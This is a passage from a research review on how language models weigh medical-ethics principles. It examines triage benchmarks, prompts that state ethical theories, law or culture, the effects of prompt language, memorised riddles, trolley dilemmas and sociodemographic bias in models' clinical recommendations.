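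Even setting justice aside, the studies conflict on whether models favor autonomy or beneficence. In the rare-disease vignettes that set the two against each other, the models consistently preferred autonomy, but in VALUEPRISM, 11 of the 12 models gave beneficence more weight. One possible explanation is that people with rare diseases often know more about their condition than their doctors do, and Zhao and colleagues include a patient's factual understanding in their definition of autonomy. Following the patient's choice may then also be the better medical decision.

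Neither study found a ranking that models apply everywhere, and Zhao and colleagues asked each model about each vignette only once. Running both sets of cases several times on the same models, with the same instructions, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the cases.

### Should models match clinicians?

The ICML 2026 abstract of the VALUEPRISM paper, then titled *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, said that some models "significantly underweight patient autonomy". The latest version's abstract omits this claim. The change is sensible, because "underweight" implies that the physicians gave autonomy the right weight, and a survey of 25 physicians cannot establish that.

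There is still good reason to worry about models that give autonomy little weight, because they will more often recommend something other than what the case says the patient or surrogate wants. That would matter even if most physicians did the same, as the doctors in Madrid did. But this worry is based on what doctors owe their patients and doesn't depend on how the panel voted.

Some researchers think models should reproduce the full range of human opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to handle reasonable disagreement. Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means adopting a particular perspective on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. All the models in VALUEPRISM fall far short of distributional pluralism.

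The best argument for distributional pluralism is that it would stop a single set of priorities from reaching every patient who uses a model. Patients can now get a second opinion from a doctor who thinks differently, but they can't get one from a model that always gives the same answer.

However, the range of opinion among doctors is itself partly a problem. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* argues that it is arbitrary and unjust for a patient's access to intensive or palliative care to depend on which physician is on duty, especially as families often don't know that another doctor would have decided differently. The paper suggests that doctors who know their colleagues would offer a treatment should offer it too, or at least tell the patient that views differ. A model that reproduced this range of opinion would also make access to care depend on chance, with no doctor involved.

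Some of the variation may also come from prejudice. Block and Nordenskjöld Syrous interviewed 19 intensive care specialists in Sweden for an abstract in the proceedings of the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine* (2020). Most thought that a doctor's personality played a major role in end-of-life decisions. Several thought that marginalised patients, especially people who use drugs, could be at greater risk of having their treatment limited. A model should not copy such prejudice, but a distribution of votes does not show which differences come from prejudice and which from reasonable disagreement.

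*Neurocritical care physicians' doubt about whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment*, an interview study, notes, however, that variation among doctors may reflect sensitivity to subtle aspects of a patient's illness that nobody can measure. The physicians in the study accepted that they disagreed with their colleagues, but they listened to one another, considered that they might be wrong and tried to reach a consensus where possible. A model that varied its answers at random would reproduce the disagreement without the sensitivity to patients or the discussion that can make it valuable.

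Distributional pluralism also requires someone to choose which population the model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between matching a whole population, a country or region, and a smaller group. On assisted dying, a model matched to Belgian doctors would give very different advice from one matched to Italian doctors. A patient might reasonably ask why it should match doctors rather than people in her own situation.

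Presenting the disagreement openly seems better than reproducing it at random. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism depends on making conflicts of value visible in the conversation, and that matching a distribution of answers does not achieve this. Chandak and colleagues report that models already do something similar. For each side of a dilemma, the researchers calculated the share of relevant principles that a model's explanation mentioned, then averaged the two shares. If two principles favour keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital and two favour letting her leave, an explanation that mentions both of the first pair and one of the second scores 0.75. The models averaged 0.86.

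Chandak and colleagues count this as Overton pluralism, but a model can mention a consideration without presenting the option it supports as reasonable. For example, it could acknowledge that the newborn's parents want treatment to continue, recommend removing the tube, and leave them with the impression that any competent doctor would agree. True coverage may also be lower than the score, because the score comes from an automated classifier and reviewers judged about 14% of its labels unjustified.

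Matching clinicians is more useful as a check than as a goal. If a model recommends an option that almost no physician would choose, that recommendation should require justification. When the panel splits 18 to 7, the vote doesn't determine what the patient should do. A good adviser would tell her, or the person deciding for her, that doctors disagree, explain what each option would mean, and help her choose according to her own values. VALUEPRISM can't test whether a model does this, because it allows only a single reply.

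## Does it help to state ethical principles, law or culture in the prompt?

If a model's default priorities don't suit a patient, a hospital or a country, the easiest remedy is to state better ones in the prompt. Several models changed their triage decisions considerably when the prompt stated how serious each kind of error would be, and models changed their treatment advice modestly when it stated the patient's wishes. A prompt can also contain an ethical theory, examples of past decisions, the local law, or information about the patient's culture, each of which affects a different part of the decision.

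| Added to the prompt | Invented example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical theory | "Choose whatever does the most good overall." | How the model weighs competing goods |
| Past decisions | Fifty earlier cases, with what this hospital's doctors chose | The same weights, without anyone having to name them |
| Law or guideline | "Assisted dying is illegal here." | Which options are open, and who has the authority to choose |
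| Culture | "Her family expects to hear bad news before she does." | Who takes part in the decision, and how much the doctor discloses |

A model may treat the language a prompt is written in as a clue about the patient, even if the user didn't intend it as one.

### Ethical theories and the TRIAGE benchmark

Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, tested whether naming an ethical theory improves decisions after a disaster. Their TRIAGE benchmark has 87 descriptions of casualties, taken from materials that train medical staff in START, an American triage protocol, and JumpSTART, its version for children. START sorts adults in a fixed order:

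1. A casualty who can walk is "minor" (green).
2. If a casualty is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe is "immediate" (red), and someone who does not is "expectant or deceased" (black).
3. A casualty who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is immediate.
4. A casualty with no pulse at the wrist, or whose fingertip takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after being pressed, is immediate.
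5. A casualty who cannot follow a simple command is immediate. Everyone left is "delayed" (yellow).

Suppose a man has broken his thigh in a bus crash. He cannot walk, but he takes 24 breaths a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand when asked. He is classed as "delayed" and may wait several hours. If he were taking 34 breaths a minute, he would be classed as "immediate". The woman beside him is not breathing and does not start when the responder opens her airway, so she is classed as "expectant", although a hospital team on a quiet day would try to resuscitate her.

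Kirch and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and two open models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The models had to put each casualty into one of the four categories. Some prompts added an instruction to follow utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total benefit, or deontology, which judges them by rules of duty. The researchers also varied whether they described the categories in the neutral words of the training materials, by the action required, or by the consequences for the patient.

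All the models except Mistral 7B consistently did better than random guessing. Accuracy was highest with neutral wording and no theory. The table shows the effect of each theory as an odds ratio, calculated from the published coefficients. A ratio of 0.40 means the odds of a correct answer fell by 60%, and a dash means the paper reports no significant effect.

| Model | Utilitarian prompt | Duty-based prompt |
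|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | – |

These are large effects. If a model sorted 70% of casualties correctly without a theory, a ratio of 0.40 would reduce that to about 49%. (The utilitarian figure for GPT-3.5 may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same estimate and confidence interval for an unrelated comparison.)

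The utilitarian prompt's lower accuracy is surprising, because START exists to save as many lives as possible. The theory may have led models to reason about the casualty instead of following the checklist. A model told to maximise welfare might rate the man with the broken thigh as immediate because early treatment would spare him hours of pain, but START has no step for pain. Alternatively, any extra text might have distracted these models. Adversarial prompts also lowered accuracy, and Kirch and colleagues did not test a harmless instruction of similar length.

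The proprietary models over-triaged more than they under-triaged, while the two open models did the reverse. Kirch and colleagues suggest that safety training made the proprietary models cautious, and they consider under-triage arguably the worse error because it neglects someone in need. After a disaster, though, over-triage also harms people, because an ambulance carrying someone who could have waited is unavailable to a patient who needs it urgently.

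The benchmark does not test much ethical reasoning, because START already specifies which casualties responders should pass over. A model could get full marks by memorising the five steps, and could lose marks for forgetting the limit of 30 breaths a minute even if it reasoned carefully about the woman's chances. Kirch and colleagues argue that START reflects how professionals make these decisions, and that its answers are more reliable than the votes of paid online annotators. That is a good defence of the answer key, but it does not support their conclusion that the models can make "sound moral decisions". They also cite a review of 20 triage systems that found none superior, so a model could depart from START and still be following another respectable protocol.

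Newer evidence on ethical theories comes from general dilemmas. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a list of 37 theories, values and reasoning strategies. The models had to select the most relevant ones and use them to decide what a described character would find acceptable. Averaged over three benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.8 points out of 100 but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.5 and Gemma3-4B's by 3.5. The models often picked several theories but used only one or two. All three improved on their original scores after Lee and colleagues trained them on examples of successful reasoning, which suggests that naming a theory is not enough unless the model has learned to apply it.

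An instruction to prioritise patient safety above all else, which in effect ranks nonmaleficence first, seemed to help in a clinical test. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2025) compared this prompt with five other styles on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six clinicians rated the answers. Critical safety problems occurred in 8.9% of responses with the safety prompt and 16.2% with a plain request. But with only five scenarios and three models, each style produced 15 responses, and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of them. A difference of one or two responses could account for the result.

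### Showing a model how one doctor decides

A hospital may find it easier to show a model its doctors' past choices than to describe the values behind them. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced, all now outdated. He reused the 200 pairs of patients from his comparison of the models' choices with his own. To illustrate such a choice, he describes a primary care doctor with one free appointment tomorrow who must choose between a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol and a 72-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes.

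Each model first decided the 200 pairs three times. Kohane then showed the models his decisions on 100 other pairs, told them to treat these as expert opinion, and had them decide the original 200 again. The table gives the average kappas.

| Model | Agreement with Kohane, before | After | Agreement between the model's own runs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
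| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Only GPT-4o agreed with Kohane more after seeing his decisions. Claude's agreement fell most on the pairs he had marked as easy, where kappa dropped from 0.22 to 0.04. Even before the models saw his decisions, none had a kappa above 0.34 on the easy pairs, so Harvard Magazine overstated how well they did on straightforward cases.

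Kohane combines the two kinds of agreement in what he calls the Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (*C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>) + λ(*P*<sub>after</sub> − *P*<sub>before</sub>)

*C* is a model's agreement with the doctor, *P* is its agreement with itself across runs, and λ, which Kohane set to 1, is the weight given to consistency. GPT-4o gained 0.09 in agreement with him and 0.33 in consistency, so its index was 0.42. Gemini's was −0.34 and Claude's was −0.37.

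A model can score higher on the index by becoming more consistent, even if it agrees less with Kohane. In another test, Kohane told the models to choose the patient who stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). GPT-4o then made identical choices in all three runs, but its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Its index was still 1.07, the highest in the study. A hospital that wanted a model to decide as its doctors do should therefore check the change in *C* separately.

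That instruction states an ethical principle, and agreement with Kohane fell in all three models. As he points out, seeing a patient one day later rarely changes how long they live, so the principle gives little guidance in these cases.

The models also failed to learn a simple local rule from examples. Kohane created three groups of patients with increasingly serious illnesses and always put the sicker group first. Claude matched him on all 20 test pairs without seeing any examples. He then changed his rule so that anyone with eye pain came first, and gave the models 81 example pairs that followed the new rule. Claude's kappa stayed at 0.31 after the examples, GPT-4o's fell from 0.25 to 0.17, and Gemini's stayed close to zero. Stating the rule in the prompt might have worked better.

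The results are noisy, since GPT-4o's gain of 0.09 in the main test was smaller than the standard deviation across its three runs. Before GPT-4o saw the examples, its repeated answers also matched less often than chance would produce, so it had hardly any stable priorities for the examples to change. Kohane may account for some of the disagreement too, because people often change their minds when they repeat difficult choices between patients. The experiment shows that examples can fail or backfire, but it provides little evidence of how current models would respond to them.

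### What the law can change

The law can rule out an option regardless of how anyone weighs the four principles. According to *Towards a European End-of-Life Regulation*, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Croatia, Greece and Estonia prohibit every form of euthanasia and assisted suicide. Dutch law protects a doctor who meets several criteria, including that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. A model's suggestion to discuss euthanasia could therefore be lawful advice in the Netherlands but propose a crime in Greece. Stating Greek law in the prompt should remove the suggestion, but stating Dutch law would not settle the case, because the doctor still has to judge whether the suffering is unbearable.

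The law can also change who decides. *Assessing Medical Students' Understanding of Do-Not-Resuscitate (DNR) Orders* describes a Saudi religious ruling from 1988, which has authority over policy and law. Under this ruling, if three competent experts consider further resuscitation futile, doctors issue a do-not-resuscitate order, whatever the patient or family wants. American rules require a full discussion with the patient or a representative, and respect for either answer. If a dying man's daughter insists on resuscitation, a model therefore needs information about the country to determine who decides. In some countries, there may be little law to put in the prompt. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions after severe brain injury, cites international surveys that found formal statutes on futile treatment were generally absent.

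Researchers have barely tested prompts that state ethical principles, law or culture. No published study seems to have added a statute to an end-of-life case and compared the model's answers with those of clinicians who work under that statute. Chandak and colleagues list steering, language and cultural framing as questions for future work on VALUEPRISM. *MedEthicEval* (2025) tests models on Chinese medical ethics, but because it uses one country's standards, it cannot show whether a model would answer differently for another country.

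*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites some indirect evidence, a 2025 study in which ChatGPT did not reliably give the right bowel cancer screening advice for each country. The right advice is a matter of fact, set out in published guidelines, so giving it should be easier than applying an end-of-life statute to a patient.

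### Language and location

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) most closely tests the effect of stating a country in the prompt. Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the case of a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, worsening vision and morning nausea. These symptoms could come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong wrote the case in six languages and ran each version 30 times, with and without a sentence placing the patient in the United States. The table shows how often the model recommended the emergency room.

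| Language of the prompt | No location (%) | Patient in the US (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Arabic | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| Chinese | 20.0 | 96.7 |
| Spanish | 13.3 | 70.0 |
| Hindi | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| Japanese | 0.0 | 46.7 |

The model rated the severity between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, so it seems to have interpreted the symptoms equally well but applied different thresholds for referral. When it translated the Japanese version into English before assessing it, the referral rate rose from zero to 36.7%. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7%, and placing them in Mumbai lowered it to zero.

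Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's customs, such as visiting a clinic first in Japan. The Tokyo and Mumbai results support this, but the table does not fit it completely. If language mattered only as a clue to location, stating that the patient was in the United States should have produced about the same rate in every language, but the rates ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese. The model may have assumed that a Chinese speaker in America had no regular doctor, or the added sentence may have had some other effect. Wong tested one case on one model and did not ask clinicians in any country what they would advise, so the experiment does not show which answers are right.

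The practical risk is clearest for people who live outside the country their language suggests. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco who does not mention her location may get advice meant for India. Wong recommends stating the patient's location in the system prompt or having the model ask for it. Stating the location needs testing in each language, since the same sentence about location had such different effects.

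A difference between languages can also come from poorer medical reasoning. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), two physicians scored answers to 180 vignettes for diagnostic accuracy and quality of reasoning, and the language of the prompt affected both. Bui and colleagues also cite a test of GPT-4o and Qwen3 on mental health, in which prompts in Chinese led to more stigmatising answers and lower estimates of depression severity than prompts in English. Underestimating depression can't be justified as respect for Chinese culture.

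People's moral judgements also vary with language. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes research on the foreign language effect, in which people become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read a dilemma in a second language. Their culture has not changed, so a model trained on human text could also give different answers in different languages for reasons unrelated to local values.

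Barabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 12 dilemmas that 1,675 Persian-English bilinguals in Iran had answered in earlier studies. Some were medical, such as whether to take a young man off a ventilator to save five patients with COVID-19. The models gave utilitarian answers in some scenarios and rule-based answers in others. This is one of the few comparisons with people outside Western countries. However, the participants were not recruited as clinicians, and their answers do not show how an Iranian intensive care unit would decide.

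### Stating the patient's culture

Culture can change who takes part in a decision and what the patient is told. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, an article on using models to support informed consent, notes that many Asian health systems formally recognise the family's role, and that in some cultures people use euphemisms for a serious illness or do not disclose it. It also warns against exaggerating the contrast, because Western patients usually consult family and friends too. A model that told every American to decide alone would therefore ignore how American patients usually make decisions.

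In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt health advice to a person's own relationship with a culture. They took norms from profiles of Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese communities and linked each norm to the values behind it. For example, they linked politeness and respect for authority to an Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions. They created 60 fictional users, each randomly assigned to accept some of their culture's values and reject others. Users followed a norm if they accepted both values behind it, avoided it if they rejected both, and were neutral if they accepted only one.

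The models answered 52 real questions from health forums for every user. In one condition the prompt contained only the question, in another it also included earlier conversations that revealed the user's habits, and in a third it stated which norms the user followed or avoided. GPT-5.2 graded the answers against a checklist. The table shows how often the answers suited users who followed a norm and users who avoided one.

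| Model | Norms followed: question only (%) | With conversations (%) | Norms stated (%) | Norms avoided: question only (%) | With conversations (%) | Norms stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.7 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 |

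(A fifth model, Qwen 3.5 397B, often failed to finish an answer when the prompt was longer.)

For users who followed the norms, stating them helped much more than the conversations did, but the models still met at most about a quarter of the checklist points. The models did better for users who avoided a norm, but mostly without adapting their advice. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% for these users when given no information about them, probably because its ordinary advice is already Western.

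All four models scored lower for users who avoided a norm when the prompt stated the norms than when it showed the conversations, although GPT-5.2's score fell by less than one point. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama also scored lower with the norms stated than with only the question, even though the prompts stating the norms said explicitly that the user did not follow the norm. Mentioning a custom may therefore lead a model to apply it even to someone who rejects it, which is the mistake a clinician would most want to avoid when adding a patient's background to a prompt.

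The low scores partly reflect a demanding and imperfect test. GPT-5.2 wrote the checklists and graded the answers, including its own. It agreed with one human annotator on 64% of the responses they checked and with the other on 62%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 74%. The users were fictional, the questions were mostly about everyday health, and no clinicians from the six communities answered them for comparison.

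A group label such as a religion is a poor guide to what one patient wants. *The use of palliative care by people of Islamic faith*, a review, includes a study in which most participants accepted withholding or withdrawing some treatments, but not fluids or tube feeding. Another study reported that mechanical ventilation was never withdrawn. *Mapping potential cultural and religious tensions in end-of-life care for Muslim patients* describes patients and families who decline pain relief because they see enduring pain as spiritual purification. A model told only that a dying woman is Muslim could use this to recommend less morphine, and she would suffer because of a belief she might never have held.

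A clinician can reduce this risk by writing down what the patient has said instead of which group she belongs to. "She wants to stay alert enough to pray and will accept some pain" gives a model far more information than "She is Muslim", and a Catholic patient could want the same thing. When nobody knows her wishes, her religion is a reason to ask the family about pain relief, but not to assume the answer.

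### Should the same question get the same answer everywhere?

Bui and colleagues divide researchers on this question into two camps. One favours consistency and holds that a correct medical answer is correct in every language, so any difference in the answer between languages is an error. The other favours adaptation and holds that good answers can depend on cultural context.

The case for consistency across languages is strongest for facts. A drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks, and wrong or incomplete advice can kill. Language is also a poor guide to culture. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. A model that adapts its answers to Spanish speakers has to guess which of them is asking.

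The case for adapting answers to local law and culture is that a supposedly neutral answer usually reflects a particular country or culture. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health. Graders using HealthBench, OpenAI's set of marking criteria for health answers, penalised its dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in America, and its breastfeeding advice for leaving out US federal law. Meeting these criteria would have made the answers worse for the women who asked.

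Professionals disagree about whether medical answers should adapt to culture. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States who worked in medicine, anthropology or language technology. Respondents chose between the view that language should not influence a medical answer and the view that answers should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country favored adapting answers to the culture, as did 57% of medical professionals in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany.

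The survey's two options leave out a position that many clinicians might prefer, which is that a model shouldn't guess a patient's culture from her language but should adapt when she says where she lives and what matters to her. The researchers also note that respondents who said yes to adaptation could have meant the medical content, the style of communication or both.

They then asked 11 open models the same question, telling each one to answer as a member of a given profession in a given country. When answering as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 83.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% of real medical professionals, and their answers hardly varied by country. Naming a country was therefore not enough to reproduce the difference between German and American doctors. The models answered an opinion question, not a clinical case, but telling a model to "respond as a Spanish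 doctor" may also fail to produce a Spanish doctor's judgement in clinical cases.

Much of the dispute disappears if we separate the parts of a decision. The probability that a patient survives with a treatment should not depend on the language of the question, although it may depend on what the local hospital can provide. The legal options depend on where she is. How much she values surviving with a severe disability depends on her, and her culture is at most weak evidence of it. Wong's rule that language should affect how a model communicates, but not what it recommends, fits this division well.

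The division does not settle what to do when a patient's wishes conflict with local custom. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her cancer is curable, and she lives where doctors usually tell the family first. Adapting to the custom would mean evading her question. Respect for autonomy favours answering it, and the custom gives the model a reason to first ask how much she wants to know. A defender of the custom might reply that even asking reveals too much.

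Kohane favours adapting models to local laws, norms and economic conditions. According to Harvard Magazine, his Human Values Project aims to compare models' decisions with those of communities in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States, and to test whether adjusting the models brings their decisions closer to the communities'. This would supply some of the missing local comparisons but would not show whether patients benefit. Bui and colleagues found that neither camp had tested whether its approach leads to better outcomes for the people who ask.

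## Do models reason about the case or repeat a familiar answer?

A model can answer a well-known dilemma sensibly because it has responded to the facts of the case, or because its training text contained the dilemma many times with the usual answer. The answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers can learn more by changing one detail and asking again. The answer should change if the detail matters and stay the same otherwise.

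Very small edits can change what an act means. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) edited a scenario in which a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" so that he does it "to shave him". Other edits should not change a model's judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma at a time, such as the weather or the time of day. A model has to pass both kinds of test, because one that always gave the same answer would pass the second without using any details of the case.

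### Altered versions of familiar cases

In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Researchers in New York and Israel changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father. According to a July 2025 release from Mount Sinai, some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

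The researchers also altered a standard ethics case in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive. In the new version the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. This mistake is more worrying than the first because a hospital that followed the advice might go to court against parents who had agreed to treatment. The release describes the models only as commercially available and gives no error rates, so we can't tell how often the mistake happens. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports a similar weakness on clinical questions written so that the familiar answer is wrong.

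Newer models still make this kind of mistake on riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because three days have passed.

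The study tested nine models ten times on each riddle and 100 people on a few riddles each. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-397B.

| | Original riddles correct (%) | Altered riddles correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell least, and Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell most. In about nine out of ten of these errors, the model had invented a trick. People mostly answered the same riddles correctly, even though the question "How is this possible?" suggests that there is a trick.

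Fascendini and colleagues tested whether memory was responsible by giving each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asking it to continue. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle more closely, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found the same error with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant should switch doors after the host opens a losing one. The researchers changed the problem so that switching was wrong, but several models still recommended switching.

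These results show that the error persisted into 2026, but they don't show that current models would still override parents who had consented. Neither test used medical cases, and Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning, which might have prevented some of the mistakes. The models in VALUEPRISM did change some answers when Chandak and colleagues reversed the meaning of a sentence, but those cases were newly written, so the models had no famous answer to repeat.

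### Medical trolley problems

The trolley problem is probably the most familiar dilemma in ethics. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues put five medical versions of the problem to 14 models in *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, a 2024 preprint updated in February 2025 and now of historical interest. Some versions came from philosophers' thought experiments, and others were more realistic, such as a mass vaccination programme. Each model answered yes or no ten times per case, and yes was always the utilitarian answer.

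The share of utilitarian answers ranged from 20% for GPT-4 and the Gemma models to 80% for Qwen-2-7B, with o1-preview at 44%. Some models endorsed amputating a limb without consent, which Sorin and colleagues say everyone would consider unethical. The percentages are less informative than they look, because a model could score 20% by always saying yes to one case and no to the other four. Yes was also always the utilitarian answer, so a model that tended to agree with any question would have received a high utilitarian score.

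Later work on the original, non-medical dilemmas suggests that models' answers depend heavily on wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and o3, with four versions of the prompt. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing someone to their death, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 2% of answers to the original prompt and 71% of answers to one of the others. For o3 the figures were 5% and 43%. Part of the change came from refusals, which were common with some wordings and not others. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that relabelling the options alone changed the apparent preferences of some older models.

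The models in VALUEPRISM changed their answers much less when Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the cases. This may be because the cases gave more clinical detail and asked the models to recommend one of two treatments, a request they are less likely to refuse. A model's answers to one wording of a trolley problem don't show that it is utilitarian, and they are an even weaker basis for predicting its clinical advice.

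### Do questionnaire answers predict recommendations?

Researchers can also ask a model about its values directly. *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind from November 2023. It used Claude 2, Bard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results describe older models. Each model completed a 57-item values questionnaire 20 times. The researchers compared the scores with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, then gave the models four dilemmas from primary care.

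Claude 2, Bard and GPT-4 rated self-direction above the human median, and power and tradition below it. GPT-3.5 did the opposite on all three values. All four models rated universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare, above the median.

GPT-3.5's unusual value profile coincided with an unusual decision in only one case. In a dilemma about flu vaccines, it chose the option associated with power 90% of the time, while the other models almost always chose the one associated with universalism. In dilemmas about contraception and end-of-life dialysis, it chose self-direction over tradition every time, as the others did. GPT-3.5 may still have ranked self-direction above tradition in its profile, even though its scores differed from the human median.

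Hadar-Shoval and colleagues conclude that the models' value profiles influence their recommendations. The evidence is thin because it comes from only four models and four dilemmas. They also cite as support the finding that a high rating for the chosen option went with a low rating for the other, but this would be expected of any model that answered consistently.

### Does the patient's identity change the answer?

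Race and income should usually make no difference to how urgently someone needs treatment. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and recommended no further tests more often for low-income patients.

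Some models also recommended more mental health assessments for certain groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* puts the rate for LGBTQIA+ groups at six to seven times that of other groups. This figure is second-hand, and without the underlying rates, a sixfold difference could mean 6% compared with 1% or 60% compared with 10%. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller version of the study, found similar patterns in models of all sizes.

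*Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions* (2025) tested nine open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B, on 100 yes-or-no dilemmas written for the study, each setting one ethical principle against another. The models answered with and without 53 social and demographic details, and all nine changed some answers. Mentioning a high income made utilitarian choices more common, while mentioning a marginalised group made choices favouring autonomy more common. These shifts were statistically significant, but with about half a million answers, even a trivial shift would be statistically significant.

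Studies that report effect sizes mostly find modest ones. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten models produced 136,000 responses about patients with bowel complaints. The odds of recommending a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for the control group, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If the control group's rate were 20%, the rates for these two groups would be about 29% and 27%.

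*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found effects in the opposite direction. Across 2.04 million responses, the 12 models were 7.7 percentage points less likely to recommend a mental health referral for homeless patients than for patients with no sociodemographic description, and 12.2 points less likely for Black transgender women. They were 4 points more likely to recommend a brain scan for low-income patients, whereas in the 1,000 emergency cases models had recommended fewer tests for this group. The differences were largest in diagnostically ambiguous cases, and clearer clinical information reduced them.

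Effects on other decisions have been even smaller. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. Adding the patient's race or sex changed some of each model's recommendations, but the largest effect was less than 6% of the distance between adjacent rating categories.

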